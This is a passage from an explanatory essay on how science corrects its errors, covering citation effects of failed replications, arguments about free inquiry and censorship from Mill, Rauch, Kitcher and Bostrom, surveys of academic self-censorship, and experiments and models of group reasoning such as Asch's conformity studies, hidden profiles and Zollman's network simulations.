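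*Failing to replicate predicts citation declines in psychology* (Clark, Connor and Isch, 2023) reports the most encouraging result. It followed 228 papers that had failed to replicate and estimated that the failure reduced their citations by 14%, from about 24 a year to 21. The loss grew over time. In economics, however, *Do Negative Replications Affect Citations?* (Coupé and Reed, 2021) found no penalty. It started from 204 replicated studies, 111 of which had failed to replicate, and compared them with unreplicated studies that had similar citation histories.

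A much larger analysis is under way, using a library of replications from many fields kept by FORRT, a network that promotes reproducible research. In May 2026 Josefina Weinerova presented preliminary work on more than 1,000 of these replications in *Do Replications Influence the Impact of Original Claims?* (2026), a talk at a meeting of SIPS, a society for improving psychological research. The analysis compares citations of studies that failed to replicate with those of matched controls. The public version of the data, FORRT's *Explore replication and reproduction evidence*, shows no apparent link between the outcome of a replication and later citations of the original study, which continue to accumulate in either case. The team describes this as a pattern in the data, not an estimate of cause and effect, because researchers don't choose at random which studies to replicate. Its confirmatory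 study, with methods fixed in advance, is still in progress.

### Why the estimates differ

The estimated effect of failed replications on citations depends on what researchers compare the failures with. Suppose psychologists lose confidence in a whole subfield and cite all its papers 10% less. Comparing each paper with its own past would show a 10% fall, which researchers might attribute to the failed replications. Comparing failures with successes in the same subfield would show no difference. Clark and colleagues compared papers with their own past, and they acknowledge that wider changes in the field could have caused some of the decline. Von Hippel compared failures with successes, which removes this problem, but a gain for the successful papers would look like a loss for the others.

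A short study would also miss most of a gradual response to a failed replication. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy had only one to four years of citations after each project, and a paper published the year after a failed replication may have been written before it. Clark and colleagues had data up to the end of 2022. The immediate drop disappeared in one of their alternative models, but citations declined further over the years in all of them.

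The samples are also small for the size of the effect. Clark and colleagues calculated that they needed about 100 failed papers to detect the immediate drop reliably, and von Hippel had 98 papers in total, including the successes. His 5 to 9% is therefore compatible with either no effect or a modest one, and it is closer to their 14% than "not significant" suggests.

Criticism may also reduce citations more for widely known papers. Coupé and Reed could find close matches mainly for obscure studies. In their strictest sample, half of the replicated papers had six citations or fewer when the replication appeared, so those papers had few to lose. Memon, West and O'Connor (2025), in *Are Widely Known Findings Easier to Retract?*, found that highly cited papers lose more of their citations after a journal withdraws them.

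Together, the studies suggest that a failed replication in psychology slightly reduces the original paper's citations, probably by between zero and a seventh. None found that it removes most of the paper's influence.

### What citations miss

Citation counts are a poor measure of belief. *Examining the Predictive Validity of NIH Peer Review Scores* argues that scientists choose references mainly to persuade readers of the value of their own work, not because the references are valid. A citation may also credit a method, place a paper in its history or criticise it. Clark and colleagues counted all citations together, though they cite estimates that 3% to 12% of citations after a failed replication are critical. Favourable citations therefore probably fell by more than 14%.

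Researchers can also change their minds without changing what they cite. Hardwicke and colleagues mention an experiment in which research psychologists who were shown replication evidence often revised their beliefs, though modestly. Outside the experiment, they might not have come across the evidence, or might have had a stake in the finding.

Citations in journals also don't show what the public reads. *Wikipedia citations to FReD replication pairs* (2026), a pilot study, looked for 1,797 replicated studies in the English Wikipedia and found 422 of them. Only 54 of these (13%) had a replication cited in an article that also cited the original. The share was slightly higher, at 16%, for studies that had failed to replicate. Some editors may have written their articles before the replication existed, but readers today get the same impression either way.

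### Criticism that reaches the reader

Retraction, in which a journal formally withdraws a paper, reduces citations much more than a failed replication does. Coupé and Reed cite two studies of biomedical research in which yearly citations fell by 65% and 69%. Journals reserve retraction for misconduct and serious error, so part of the difference comes from the severity of the fault. A retraction also has advantages over a failed replication because the journal itself issues the notice.

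*Editorial Decisions May Perpetuate Belief in Invalid Research Findings* (Eriksson and Simpson, 2013) reports three experiments on how people respond to failed replications. Belief in an invalidated finding fell sharply when the failed replication appeared in the same journal as the original, and when the original authors accepted that it overturned their conclusion. Neither condition is common, because replications often appear in a different journal and authors have reasons not to concede.

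FORRT's project *Making Replications Count* tries to solve the problem without the help of editors or authors. A browser extension shows known replications beside a paper in search results, and a plug-in marks replicated studies in a researcher's reference library. The project has also registered a randomised trial of sending preprint authors a notice about relevant replications (preprints are papers posted before peer review). The trial should show whether authors leave out replications largely because they don't know about them, or because it is hard to get people to revise their papers.

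### The capacity to check

Criticism takes time, and the number of papers is growing faster than the number of people who can check them. arXiv, a server where scientists post preprints, received 20,569 submissions in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026, and the latest batch generated almost 9,000 support tickets. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, explains that AI tools have removed the practical limit on how fast anyone can write papers. On 1 October arXiv therefore limited each submitter to two papers a month, as a stopgap while it improves its moderation and works out good practice. Avasthi (2026) objects that the cap ties the amount of science entering the record to the hours that volunteer moderators can spare, when it should depend on how much science people are doing. The objection has force, but other readers will run out of time too. In the model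 of the feedback loop, more papers mean more new errors a year, and a fixed number of readers will catch a smaller fraction of them.

AI may also make it possible to check more published work. *An AI-Powered Multiverse Analysis of Empirical Finance Research* (2026) used AI to re-estimate 305 published claims about how real events, such as a scandal or a merger, affect financial markets and firms. A claim counted as reproduced if the new estimate had the same sign as the original, a similar size and adequate statistical support. By this standard 177 claims failed, including 60 whose new estimates had the opposite sign and 42 that met none of the three conditions. Loosening the statistical requirement raised the share that passed only from 42% to 47%. The failures suggest where to look for errors but do not confirm them, because competent analysts often disagree. In SCORE's robustness check,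 only 34% of the human re-analyses came within a narrow margin of the original estimate.

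## The case for free inquiry and its limits

Usually nobody tries to stop scientists from reporting a failed replication, though the report may get few readers. On some subjects, however, people do try to suppress criticism. Free inquiry is the freedom to investigate any question, state any conclusion and challenge any claim without penalty for the content. Penalties hinder a group from correcting its errors by deterring people who notice them from speaking up. The best-known argument against such penalties is in chapter 2 of *On Liberty* (1859), by the English philosopher John Stuart Mill.

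### Mill's argument

Mill asks what people lose by silencing an opinion that nearly everyone rejects. The answer depends on whether the opinion is true, partly true or false.

If a suppressed opinion is true, the people who suppress it lose the chance to correct a mistake. They may be certain that it is false, but Mill says that refusing to hear an opinion for that reason assumes their own infallibility. One of his examples is Marcus Aurelius, whom he thought the best ruler of his age but who persecuted the Christians. The argument assumes both that people make mistakes and that discussion corrects errors more often than it spreads them. Mill believed that "wrong opinions and practices gradually yield to fact and argument" (quoted in Eigi 2012, *Two Millian Arguments*). He accepted that persecution can defeat truth, since persecutors had put down the Reformation many times before Luther,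 but he thought that later generations tend to rediscover a suppressed truth.

If the opinion is partly true, it may contain something that the accepted view lacks. Mill's example is Jean-Jacques Rousseau, who praised the simple life when educated Europeans admired civilisation. Mill thought the Europeans were nearer the truth overall, but that Rousseau had noticed what they were missing. This step works only if listeners can take the true part and leave the rest. Mill admitted that open argument often hardens the views of the people arguing, and expected the benefit to go to calmer bystanders.

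Mill thinks people need to hear an opinion even if it is entirely false. He argues that those who never have to defend a true belief come to hold it as a prejudice, without knowing the grounds for it, and in time forget what it means. This argument assumes that understanding a truth has value beyond believing it, and that a real opponent teaches it better than a textbook does. The argument is weakest on settled questions. Mill exempted mathematics, where all the argument is on one side, and Kitcher, in *Constraints on Free Inquiry* (2001), asks whether scientists can realistically keep confronting doctrines they discarded long ago.

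### Does fallibility rule out all suppression?

Mill himself raises the objection that governments levy taxes and fight wars based on opinions that may be wrong, so they should also be able to prohibit opinions they believe to be false and dangerous.

Mill replies that presuming an opinion true because it has survived every opportunity to refute it is very different from assuming it true in order to prevent its refutation. A hospital committee can reasonably approve a new blood thinner today, though it could be mistaken, because a pharmacist can report a case of bleeding tomorrow. If the committee forbids such reports, it will hear of no bleeding whether or not the drug is safe. The absence of reports then has a likelihood ratio of 1, so it gives the committee no reason for confidence in the drug.

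Mill argues that a censor who concedes that an opinion could be true cannot justify suppressing it merely by calling it harmful, because the usefulness of an opinion is itself a matter of opinion and just as open to dispute. People cannot judge fairly whether an opinion is harmful if nobody may defend it.

Human fallibility is a strong reason to keep every restriction open to challenge, but it does not show that restriction is always wrong. Suppose an authority bans 100 opinions, each with an independent 1% chance of being true. There is a 63% chance that at least one of them is true (1 − 0.99^100), so a series of bans that each look safe is likely to suppress a truth. But if each opinion also had an independent 1% chance of leading to a massacre, there would be a 63% chance that allowing them all would lead to at least one massacre, which would count in favour of the bans. People can be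 wrong about an opinion's harm as well as its truth, so they have to weigh both risks when deciding whether to ban it.

Mill accepted some limits. In the next chapter he says that a newspaper may print the opinion that corn dealers starve the poor, but that the law may punish someone who delivers it to an angry mob outside a corn dealer's house. The limit applies to the occasion, so people remain free to argue for the opinion elsewhere.

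### Rauch's two rules

Some people worry that free inquiry obliges a society to treat every opinion as equally good. The American journalist Jonathan Rauch answers them in *Kindly Inquisitors* (1993). As the reviewer notes in *Campus Correctness* (1995), the book's case is mainly about knowledge rather than law. Rauch proposes two rules for deciding what counts as knowledge:

- No one gets the final say. People may treat a claim as knowledge only if somebody could in principle show it to be wrong, and only as long as it survives attempts to do so.
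- No one has personal authority. A claim is established only if checking it gives the same result whoever does the checking and whoever made the claim.

Under these rules, people can say what they like, but the committee's chair cannot establish that a drug works by citing his rank, and a patient cannot establish that it made her ill by sincerely believing it did. A preacher may tell a congregation that the earth is 6,000 years old, but has no right to have a school teach this as science until the claim survives the same tests as its rivals. Rauch therefore does not consider it censorship to leave the claim out of a biology textbook.

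The rules are close to Merton's universalism and organised scepticism, but Rauch applies them to the whole of society. They depend on people who are willing to do the checking and on editors and teachers who respect the results. They don't prevent many people from believing a claim that no scientist accepts as knowledge, or from acting on it.

### Research that harms a disadvantaged group

Kitcher starts from that gap in a 1997 article, *An Argument About Free Inquiry*, and restates his argument in the 2001 chapter. He reads Mill as valuing free speech chiefly because it helps people choose and pursue their own idea of a good life. On this reading, if some research makes that harder for people who are already worse off than most, Mill's own principles count against that research.

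Kitcher imagines a society in which one group is worse off, partly because people used to think its members naturally inferior. Few say so in public any more, but many still half believe it. Scientists now propose to study whether members of the group are naturally less suited to some valued role. Kitcher argues that they should not do so if these conditions hold:

- If people take the evidence to support the claim, old attitudes will partly return and the group's lives will get worse, for example because the state cuts programmes that help them. If people take it to refute the claim, very little will improve.
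- People give the claim more credence than the evidence warrants.
- The evidence will probably be indecisive. A careful judge would put the probability of the claim at about 0.5, but most people would treat it as nearly certain.

Suppose, for illustration, that the research has a 10% chance of clearly supporting the claim, an 80% chance of being indecisive and a 10% chance of clearly refuting it. The public accepts the claim in the first two cases, which lowers the group's wellbeing by 20 units, while a clear refutation raises it by 1 unit. The expected change in wellbeing is 0.9 × (−20) + 0.1 × 1 = −17.9. The public also learns little, because it would usually have accepted the claim even if it were false.

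Kitcher thinks that some research into the genetics of race, sex and ability meets these conditions. His evidence for the bias is that, since the skull measurers of the nineteenth century, each supposed proof of natural inequality has won wide acceptance until critics refuted it, and another has appeared a few years later. He concedes that showing the social harm would take much sociological work. Hicks cites later research on how people have used human genetics to justify white supremacist violence, including the 2022 mass shooting in Buffalo, New York.

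Defenders of research on racial differences in intelligence often compare themselves to Galileo, who also offended respectable opinion. Kitcher replies that Galileo and Darwin contradicted what nearly everybody believed, so people were biased against their views. A scientist who announces such a difference contradicts what most academics say but agrees with what many other people privately suspect.

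Kitcher concludes that scientists have a moral duty to leave such questions alone. In the 2001 chapter he opposes a ban, because it would suggest that officials were hiding an unpleasant truth. If a white child asked why nobody may study racial differences, the natural answer would be that everyone knows what the study would show. He doubts that withdrawing public money would work any better. In *Why Scholars Won't Research Group Differences*, the philosopher Mark Mercer, a critic, says that Kitcher goes further in the 1997 article and a 2011 book, where he also calls on universities to actively discourage the research.

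### Replies to Kitcher

Robert Talisse and Scott Aikin, whose 2007 reply Eigi summarises, objected that only conscientious scientists would follow Kitcher's proposal. That would leave the field to people who don't mind the consequences, and its results would get worse. Kitcher answered that some of the research would not happen, and that conscientious scientists could expose the errors in the rest. But finding those errors requires knowing the field well, so some conscientious scientists would have to keep working in it or close to it, which gives up part of his proposal.

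Other critics would change who does the research. In *Science, Biases, and the Threat of Global Pessimism*, Wray argues that bias is common throughout science and that the way to stop people from accepting hypotheses because they serve an interest is to include scientists with different interests and assumptions. James Brown also recommends a more diverse research community, although he sees nothing wrong with banning some research.

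Eigi's own reply draws on Longino. The research that worries Kitcher depends on assumptions that its practitioners seldom defend, for example that social achievement follows directly from biology. If they ignore sound criticism of these assumptions, they fail Longino's condition of uptake, and other scientists can refuse to treat their results as knowledge without anyone banning the research. This protects the scientific community's own beliefs well, but Kitcher is worried about the public, which seldom hears of such a refusal. Even scientists who cited criticised papers mostly failed to cite the critical letters.

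The hardest question for Kitcher is who decides that his conditions hold. Predicting that the evidence will be indecisive requires knowledge of the subject, which people gained through the kind of research he wants them to give up. His proposal is more convincing for questions with a long record of failed attempts than for new ones.

### True information that enables harm

Kitcher is concerned with claims that people believe on too little evidence, but true information can also be dangerous. *Information Hazards* (2011), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, defines information hazards as risks from spreading true information that may cause harm or enable somebody to cause it. Mill's main reason for letting people speak is that they may be right, but that is no reassurance here, because an accurate recipe for a nerve gas is more dangerous than a mistaken one.

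*Types of information hazards* lists Bostrom's categories. A data hazard lies in specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal virus. An idea hazard lies in a general idea, which can be dangerous even without details. An attention hazard comes from pointing out already public information to people who might misuse it.

Bostrom describes how information can do harm but does not propose a general policy of secrecy. He starts from the common presumption in favour of knowledge, and suggests that the best reason for an uncompromising commitment to free inquiry may itself concern a hazard, since allowing convenient exceptions may wear down fragile norms of seeking and reporting the truth.

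Clark, Jussim and colleagues (2023) accept in *Prosocial motives underlie scientific censorship by scientists* that it may be reasonable to consider the dangers of publishing when they are extreme and demonstrable, as with research that makes a pandemic or nuclear war more likely. But they point out that knowledge has a strong record of improving human life. They want scientists to measure the supposed harms openly instead of leaving the judgement to a few editors.

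Secrecy can also hinder the people who would prevent the harm. In 2011 two research teams made versions of the H5N1 bird flu virus that could spread through the air between ferrets. An American advisory board asked the journals Nature and Science to publish the conclusions without the details that would let others repeat the work. Opponents replied that health laboratories needed to know which mutations to watch for in birds. In March 2012 the board reviewed revised manuscripts and recommended publishing both.

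### Declining, withholding and forbidding

These arguments support different kinds of restriction, and some do more damage to a group's accuracy than others.

A scientist who declines to pursue a question, as Kitcher recommends, leaves everyone else free to pursue it. The group may stay ignorant for longer, but it can know that it is ignorant. If nobody has studied whether a difference between two groups of people is innate, it is accurate to say that nobody knows. Scientists who abstain on Kitcher's grounds cannot also claim that research has settled the question in the way they prefer.

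Scientists can publish a result without the method needed to repeat it, but readers then have to trust the few people who have seen the details. The SCORE programme found that outsiders could reproduce far fewer results when they lacked the original data and code. That drawback may be worth accepting for a data hazard, where the danger lies in the details. Withholding the method does much less about an idea hazard, because announcing that something is possible already gives the idea away.

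Forbidding a conclusion does the most damage. Suppose ten teams study whether a new blood thinner causes strokes. If the drug is safe, nine will find no harm. If it is dangerous, three will still find no harm because their studies are small. Readers who see every result can use these proportions to judge the drug's safety. But if journals print only the reassuring results, every published paper will be reassuring in both cases. Anyone who knows about the policy will then have reason to distrust the literature, even if the drug is safe.

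### Taboos among psychology professors

Mill thought that, for anyone who needs a job, other people's opinion can suppress a view as effectively as the law, because losing the means to earn a living is as bad as prison. To find out how such pressure affects scientists, Clark, Fjeldmark and colleagues interviewed 41 academics about which conclusions were taboo and chose ten for a survey (*Taboos and Self-Censorship Among U.S. Psychology Professors*, 2024). In late 2021 they emailed 4,603 psychology professors at 133 leading American universities and received 470 responses. The professors rated, from 0 to 100, how confident they were that each conclusion was true, how reluctant they would be to share their view of it at a professional event, and how strongly scholars should be discouraged from testing it. The table gives the average answers for six of the ten.

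| Statement | Confidence that it is true | Reluctance to share a view | Wish to discourage research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual coercion probably evolved because it gave some men an advantage | 53 | 50 | 18 |
| Biological sex is binary for the vast majority of people | 66 | 43 | 9 |
| Academia discriminates against Black people | 59 | 42 | 6 |
| Genes explain at least 10% of the variance in race differences in intelligence scores | 29 | 40 | 23 |
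| Gender bias is not the main reason for the shortage of women in science and engineering | 45 | 38 | 9 |
| Demographic diversity often makes a workplace perform worse | 21 | 26 | 9 |

For each of the ten statements, some professors were completely certain that it was true and others that it was false. On nine of them, professors who thought the statement was true were more reluctant to share their view (correlations from 0.15 to 0.50). The exception was the statement about discrimination against Black people in academia, where those who doubted it were more reluctant.

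This selective silence makes opinion look more one-sided than it is. If 100 professors are evenly split on a claim, and 40% of those who accept it say so while 80% of those who reject it do, an observer hears 20 professors for the claim and 40 against. These numbers are invented, but the survey suggests that the real distortion is in the same direction. Kitcher may therefore be right about the public even though the pressure inside psychology is in the opposite direction.

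The professors most feared an attack on social media (an average of 64 out of 100), followed by ostracism (55) and insulting labels (53). Fear of losing their jobs averaged 18. Tenure, a permanent post that is hard to lose, gives little protection against the penalties they feared most, and professors who probably had it were about as reluctant to speak (40) as those without it (41).

Few professors wanted to impose those penalties. When asked how to treat a scholar who offers a genetic or evolutionary explanation for racial or gender differences in achievement, the professors strongly supported ordinary scientific criticism, with an average rating of 93. Support averaged 12 for refusing to publish the work whatever its merits and 6 for firing the scholar. About 42% said that nobody should ever suppress a finding in social science. Another 34% would accept suppression only with evidence that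 nothing else could prevent the harm, and 18% would accept it with clear evidence of harm. Clark and colleagues could not tell whether a small minority causes most of the fear or professors overestimate how many colleagues would punish them.

About 90% of the professors did not reply. The respondents resembled the whole population in age, gender, rank and politics, but people with strong feelings about taboos may have been more willing to take part, and the most frightened may have stayed away. The survey covered one discipline in one country in 2021, and the team did not register its analysis in advance. The survey also measured reluctance rather than actual silence, so an average of 40 does not mean that 40% of professors censor themselves.

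### Scientists as censors

In a 2023 paper, Clark, Jussim and colleagues define scientific censorship as action to keep an idea from an audience for reasons other than poor quality. They argue that much of it comes from scientists who want to protect themselves, their colleagues or vulnerable groups. They cite records from the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE), an American free speech organisation, of 486 scholars targeted for their teaching or research between 2000 and June 2023. In 64 of these cases, scholars targeted a colleague's scholarship, and nearly all involved worries about harm. Such records cover only cases that became known, so they give little evidence of how common censorship is.

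Journals have begun to treat harm as a reason for rejecting papers. In 2020 Nature Communications retracted an article reporting that young female scientists had more influential careers after working with senior men than with senior women. The journal then promised to pay more attention to potential harm. Nature Human Behaviour later said that it might reject or retract articles that could undermine the dignity of human groups, which means its editors may turn down a sound study because of its conclusion.

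It is hard to prove that a particular rejection was censorship, because nearly every study has flaws that a hostile reviewer can cite. Clark and colleagues describe an experiment that avoids this problem. Researchers sent university ethics boards proposals that were identical except for the kind of discrimination they would study. The boards rejected more of the proposals about discrimination against white men. They gave respectable reasons, such as a small sample, but applied them unevenly.

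Two surveys cover academics outside psychology. In a national survey of American faculty at four-year colleges, 34% said colleagues had pressed them to avoid controversial research, and 25% were very or extremely likely to censor themselves in academic publications. A broader measure from the same survey gives 91%, but it counts anyone who was at least somewhat likely to hold back in any setting, including social media. In a 2023 survey of New Zealand academics by the Free Speech Union, 53% said they were not free to state controversial opinions, and 26% said they were not free to do the research of their choice. Gray, a critic of the 2023 paper, filed an official complaint about the New Zealand survey's credibility because so few people answered it. Clark, al-Gharbi and colleagues (2024), in *Reply to Darlow and Gray*, agree that the survey may overstate or understate the real rates.

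Darlow and Gray also argue that censorship sometimes prevents harm, and that it would be unnecessary if vulnerable groups took part in the research about them. Clark and colleagues answer with the case of Roland Fryer, a Black economist from a poor community. Fryer found no racial difference in whom the police shoot, and said colleagues had warned him not to publish because it would ruin his career. His case shows that an author's background doesn't always prevent such pressure, though one case can't establish how often participation fails to prevent it.

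Neither side can say whether censorship does more good than harm, because nobody has collected the data. The 2023 paper proposes asking editors and scientists to forecast the damage a controversial study will do, then comparing their forecasts with what happens. Researchers could also compare the effects of retracting an inflammatory paper with those of publishing a critical commentary beside it.

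## When discussion makes a group more accurate and when it does not

People who are free to speak can still talk one another into a mistake. Psychologists have compared groups that discuss a problem with people who work on it alone, and found that discussion helps a great deal on some problems. On others, the group does no better than its members would alone, or fails to use what one of them knew.

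### A logic puzzle

One of the largest gains came from a puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason devised in the 1960s. Four cards, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other, show E, K, 4 and 7. The task is to choose the cards you must turn over to check the rule that any card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. Most people pick E, or E and 4. The right answer is E and 7, because a vowel behind the 7 would break the rule and nothing behind the 4 could.

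In *Collaborative Reasoning* (1998), David Moshman and Molly Geil gave the puzzle to 143 students. Of the students who worked alone, 9% chose the right cards, compared with 70% of the groups of five or six that discussed it from the start and 80% of the groups whose members had first tried it alone.

Some of these groups probably worked out an answer that none of their members had found alone. If each student has a 9% chance of solving the puzzle, a group of five has a 38% chance of including a solver (1 − 0.91^5), and a group of six has a 43% chance. The groups succeeded more often than that. However, there were only 20 groups, and later experiments with reasoning problems found smaller gains, from 9% to 50% in one case and from 20% to 63% in another.

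### Making arguments and judging them

In *Why Do Humans Reason?* (2011), Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber argue that people evolved the ability to reason mainly to persuade others and to decide whether to be persuaded. A speaker benefits from finding points for their own side, and can start with weak ones because listeners will object if they need something better. A listener benefits from telling good arguments from bad. If this is right, we would expect people to argue lazily and one-sidedly but judge other people's arguments well, at least when they disagree and want the right answer.

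In *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning* (2016), Trouche, Johansson and colleagues asked people to solve simple reasoning problems and justify their answers, then showed them one of their own justifications as if somebody else had written it. More than half of those who didn't notice rejected their own justification, and they were more likely to reject it when their original answer had been wrong.

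Mercier and colleagues found that the arguments people exchanged did more than their confidence to explain why groups did better, which counts against the rival explanation that groups simply follow their most confident member. They used problems like this one. Anna is looking at Ben, and Ben is looking at Carl. Anna is married and Carl is not. Is a married person looking at an unmarried one? Many people answer that they cannot tell, because they don't know whether Ben is married. But the answer is yes. If Ben is married, he is looking at Carl, who is not, and if Ben is unmarried, Anna is looking at him. One person who sees this can convince a group of confident people who don't.

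People can also learn from one another without exchanging arguments. Maciejovsky and Budescu (2007), in *Collective Induction Without Cooperation?*, replaced discussion of Wason's puzzle with competitive auctions, in which people had no common goal. The participants learned about as much as members of discussion groups. Maciejovsky and Budescu attribute this to the pooling of information and the feedback people got from their winnings and losses.

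These puzzles all have answers that one person can demonstrate to another, but many questions do not, and groups may then have little to go on besides confidence. In *When Are Two Heads Better than One and Why?* (2012), Asher Koriat paired people who never met and, on each question, took the answer of the more confident one. The answers chosen this way were more accurate than the better individual's when most people tended to be right, but less accurate when most people were wrong, because people feel most confident about the answers that others would also give. The hospital committee can settle a dosing error by pointing to the trial report, but it has no such demonstration for a hunch that a drug will suit frail patients.

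### Conformity and the lone dissenter

A demonstrable answer does a group little good if nobody will state it. Experiments by the psychologist Solomon Asch, summarised in his *Opinions and Social Pressure* (1955), showed how hard stating it can be. In groups of seven to nine, students looked at a line and said aloud which of three others matched it in length. All but one student in each group were working for Asch, and on 12 of the 18 trials these assistants all gave the same wrong answer before the real participant answered. The 123 participants gave the wrong answer on 36.8% of those trials, compared with less than 1% for people who judged the lines alone. About a quarter of the participants never gave in.

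In Asch's line-judging experiments, three opponents had nearly the full effect on a participant's answers, and adding more changed little. Breaking the opponents' unanimity mattered far more. Participants made only a quarter as many errors when one of Asch's assistants gave the right answers, and their errors also fell, to 9%, when an assistant chose a line that was further off than the majority's. But if a partner who had been answering correctly joined the majority halfway through, participants gave in about as often as if they had never had support.

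Asch's result has held up, though its size varies. *Culture and Conformity* (Bond and Smith, 1996) combined 133 studies from 17 countries and found that conformity in the United States had declined since the 1950s. *The Power of Social Influence* (Franzen and Mader, 2023) repeated Asch's experiment with 210 people in Switzerland and found an error rate of 33%, which fell to 25% when participants were paid for correct answers.

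The effect of the dissenter suggests that the silence psychology professors reported about taboo conclusions may reinforce itself, because each doubter who keeps quiet leaves the next one without an ally. But Asch's participants were strangers who would never meet again, so they had little to fear from disagreeing and no working relationship to draw on. Colleagues may conform either more or less than they did.

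### Facts that only one member knows

A group can also fail when everyone speaks honestly. Suppose three doctors must choose between two drugs. Drug A has six advantages, and each doctor knows a different two. Drug B has four, and every doctor knows all of them. Each doctor therefore knows of more advantages for B and arrives preferring it. They could discover that A has more advantages only by pooling what they know. Psychologists call this situation a hidden profile.

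Garold Stasser and William Titus introduced the method in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making* (1985). Groups of four students chose one of three candidates for student body president, one of whom was clearly the best when all the facts were known. When every member had read all the facts, 83% of the groups chose the best candidate. When the researchers divided that candidate's strengths among the members, 18% of the groups did. About 23% of the members of these groups had preferred the best candidate before they talked, so discussion gave them no advantage.

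Discussion can fail to make a group more accurate partly because facts that everyone knows are more likely to come up than facts that only one person knows. Suppose each member of a four-person group independently has a 30% chance of mentioning any fact they know. A fact that all four know then has a 76% chance of coming up (1 − 0.7^4), compared with 30% for a fact that only one knows. The members therefore spend most of the meeting telling one another what they already know, and each repetition seems to confirm the choice they came in with.

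In *Twenty-Five Years of Hidden Profiles in Group Decision Making* (2012), Lu, Yuan and McLeod pooled 65 studies with more than 3,000 groups. Groups with a hidden profile, where the information needed to find the best answer was split among members, were eight times less likely to find it than groups in which everyone had all the information. Experimenters design these situations to be misleading, so the studies don't show how often real committees face them.

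Disagreement at the start of a discussion helps a group decide accurately. In *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations* (2006), Schulz-Hardt and colleagues had 135 groups of three choose among four job applicants. Groups whose members all began with the same wrong favourite almost never chose the best applicant. Groups whose members began with different favourites did so more often, even when none of those favourites was right, mostly because they discussed the case more intensively.

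### Sincere dissent and the devil's advocate

Appointing a devil's advocate may help a group less than having a sincere dissenter. *Devil's Advocate versus Authentic Dissent* (2001), by Charlan Nemeth, Keith Brown and John Rogers, compared groups in which one person argued against the majority out of conviction with groups in which the experimenters had openly assigned someone that role. Some groups knew that their advocate privately agreed with the assigned position, some knew that the advocate disagreed with it, and some did not know the advocate's view. The sincere dissenters prompted more and better original ideas than any of the advocates, including those who believed the position. In a related experiment that year, Nemeth and other colleagues found that an assigned advocate led people to think up more support for the view they already held.

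Nemeth's explanation is that people can treat an assigned critic's objections as a performance, but cannot so easily dismiss someone who keeps disagreeing to their own disadvantage. However, her team measured the ideas that people produced, and a group can have many ideas and still decide wrongly. An assigned critic may also be better than none. When Charles Schwenk (1990) pooled earlier experiments on business decisions, people who heard a devil's advocate decided better than people who heard only an expert's recommendation. So the hospital committee would gain more by inviting the pharmacist who doubts the dosing table than by asking one of the table's authors to play the doubter. If nobody doubts the table, asking an author to argue against it is still worthwhile.

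### When following others is rational

A group can go wrong even when its members are rational, not just when they are timid or careless. Kevin Zollman, the philosopher who modelled networks of researchers, gives a simple example in *Beliefs and Social Networks* (2025). A bag holds red and blue marbles. People take turns drawing three marbles in private and then announcing which colour they think is more common. You are fourth in line, and you draw two blue and one red. The three people before you have all announced red.

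The first person to announce red must have drawn at least two reds. Together with your marbles, that makes three of each colour, or four red and two blue. The second announcement makes red slightly more likely still, so you announce red, and so does everyone behind you. Nobody learns that you drew two blue marbles. If the first few people happen to draw misleading marbles, the whole line can settle on the wrong colour even though all their marbles taken together point to the right one.

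Economists call this an information cascade, and laboratory groups do fall into cascades. In some experiments, people who ignored the others and announced what their own marbles suggested gave useful information to everyone after them. The cascade would also stop if people reported their marbles as well as their conclusions.

### Giving up on the better treatment

Researchers usually do share their evidence, but sharing can also go wrong when people learn about a method only by using it. Zollman borrowed his model from the economists Venkatesh Bala and Sanjeev Goyal, and introduced it with a small case in *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (2007).

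Four medical researchers can use an old treatment, whose success rate they know, or a new one that may be better or worse. Each uses the one they think is better. They learn nothing about the new treatment by using the old one. The new treatment is in fact better, but each trial of it has a 0.4 chance of a discouraging result. If it were worse, the chance would be 0.6. By Bayes' theorem, a discouraging result multiplies a researcher's odds that the new treatment is better by 0.4 ÷ 0.6, or two thirds.

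Researchers C and D start out favouring the new treatment, try it, and each get a discouraging result. The table shows how likely each then thinks it is that the new treatment is better.

| Researcher | At the start | If all share their results | If nobody shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.33 | 0.18 | 0.33 |
| B | 0.49 | 0.30 | 0.49 |
| C | 0.51 | 0.32 | 0.41 |
| D | 0.66 | 0.46 | 0.56 |

For example, D starts with odds of 0.66 to 0.34, or 1.94. Two discouraging results multiply them by 4/9 to give 0.86, which is a probability of 0.46. If all four share their results, everyone's probability is below 0.5, so nobody will ever test the new treatment again. This happens in the first round with probability 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. If D had not heard about C's result, D would have kept testing it.

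Extending the example gives the chance that the researchers ever give up. If an encouraging result multiplies the odds by 3/2, it cancels one discouraging result. D then gives up once discouraging results outnumber encouraging ones by two, and C, who starts barely in favour, gives up once they do so by one. By a standard result about random walks, the probability that discouraging results ever lead by one is 0.4 ÷ 0.6 = 2/3, and the probability that they ever lead by two is (2/3)², or 4/9.

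If all four share everything, D is the last to give up, and the group loses the better treatment with probability 4/9, or 44%, the same risk as if D worked alone. If C and D both test the treatment but do not hear from each other, C gives up with probability 2/3 and D with probability 4/9. Their results are independent, so the chance that both give up is 8/27, or 30%. Sharing raises the risk because it makes them fail together. It also makes them faster when things go well, because all four then run trials and learn from every one. If C or D turns out to be right, the others still need to hear about it, so Zollman recommends few links between researchers, but not none.

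### The Zollman effect

Zollman then simulated larger groups with random starting beliefs, running each arrangement 10,000 times. In a ring, researchers saw only their two neighbours' results, while in a complete network they saw everyone's. The ring was slower but more reliable. He also tried every possible network of up to six people. Four of the five most reliable had the fewest links that would keep everyone connected, while the five fastest were complete or missing at most three links.

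In 2010 he reported that stubbornness has the same benefit. Researchers with strong initial opinions do not drop a method after a little bad luck, so they can safely share everything. But researchers who were both stubborn and poorly connected often failed to agree at all. The group needs a period of disagreement that eventually ends.

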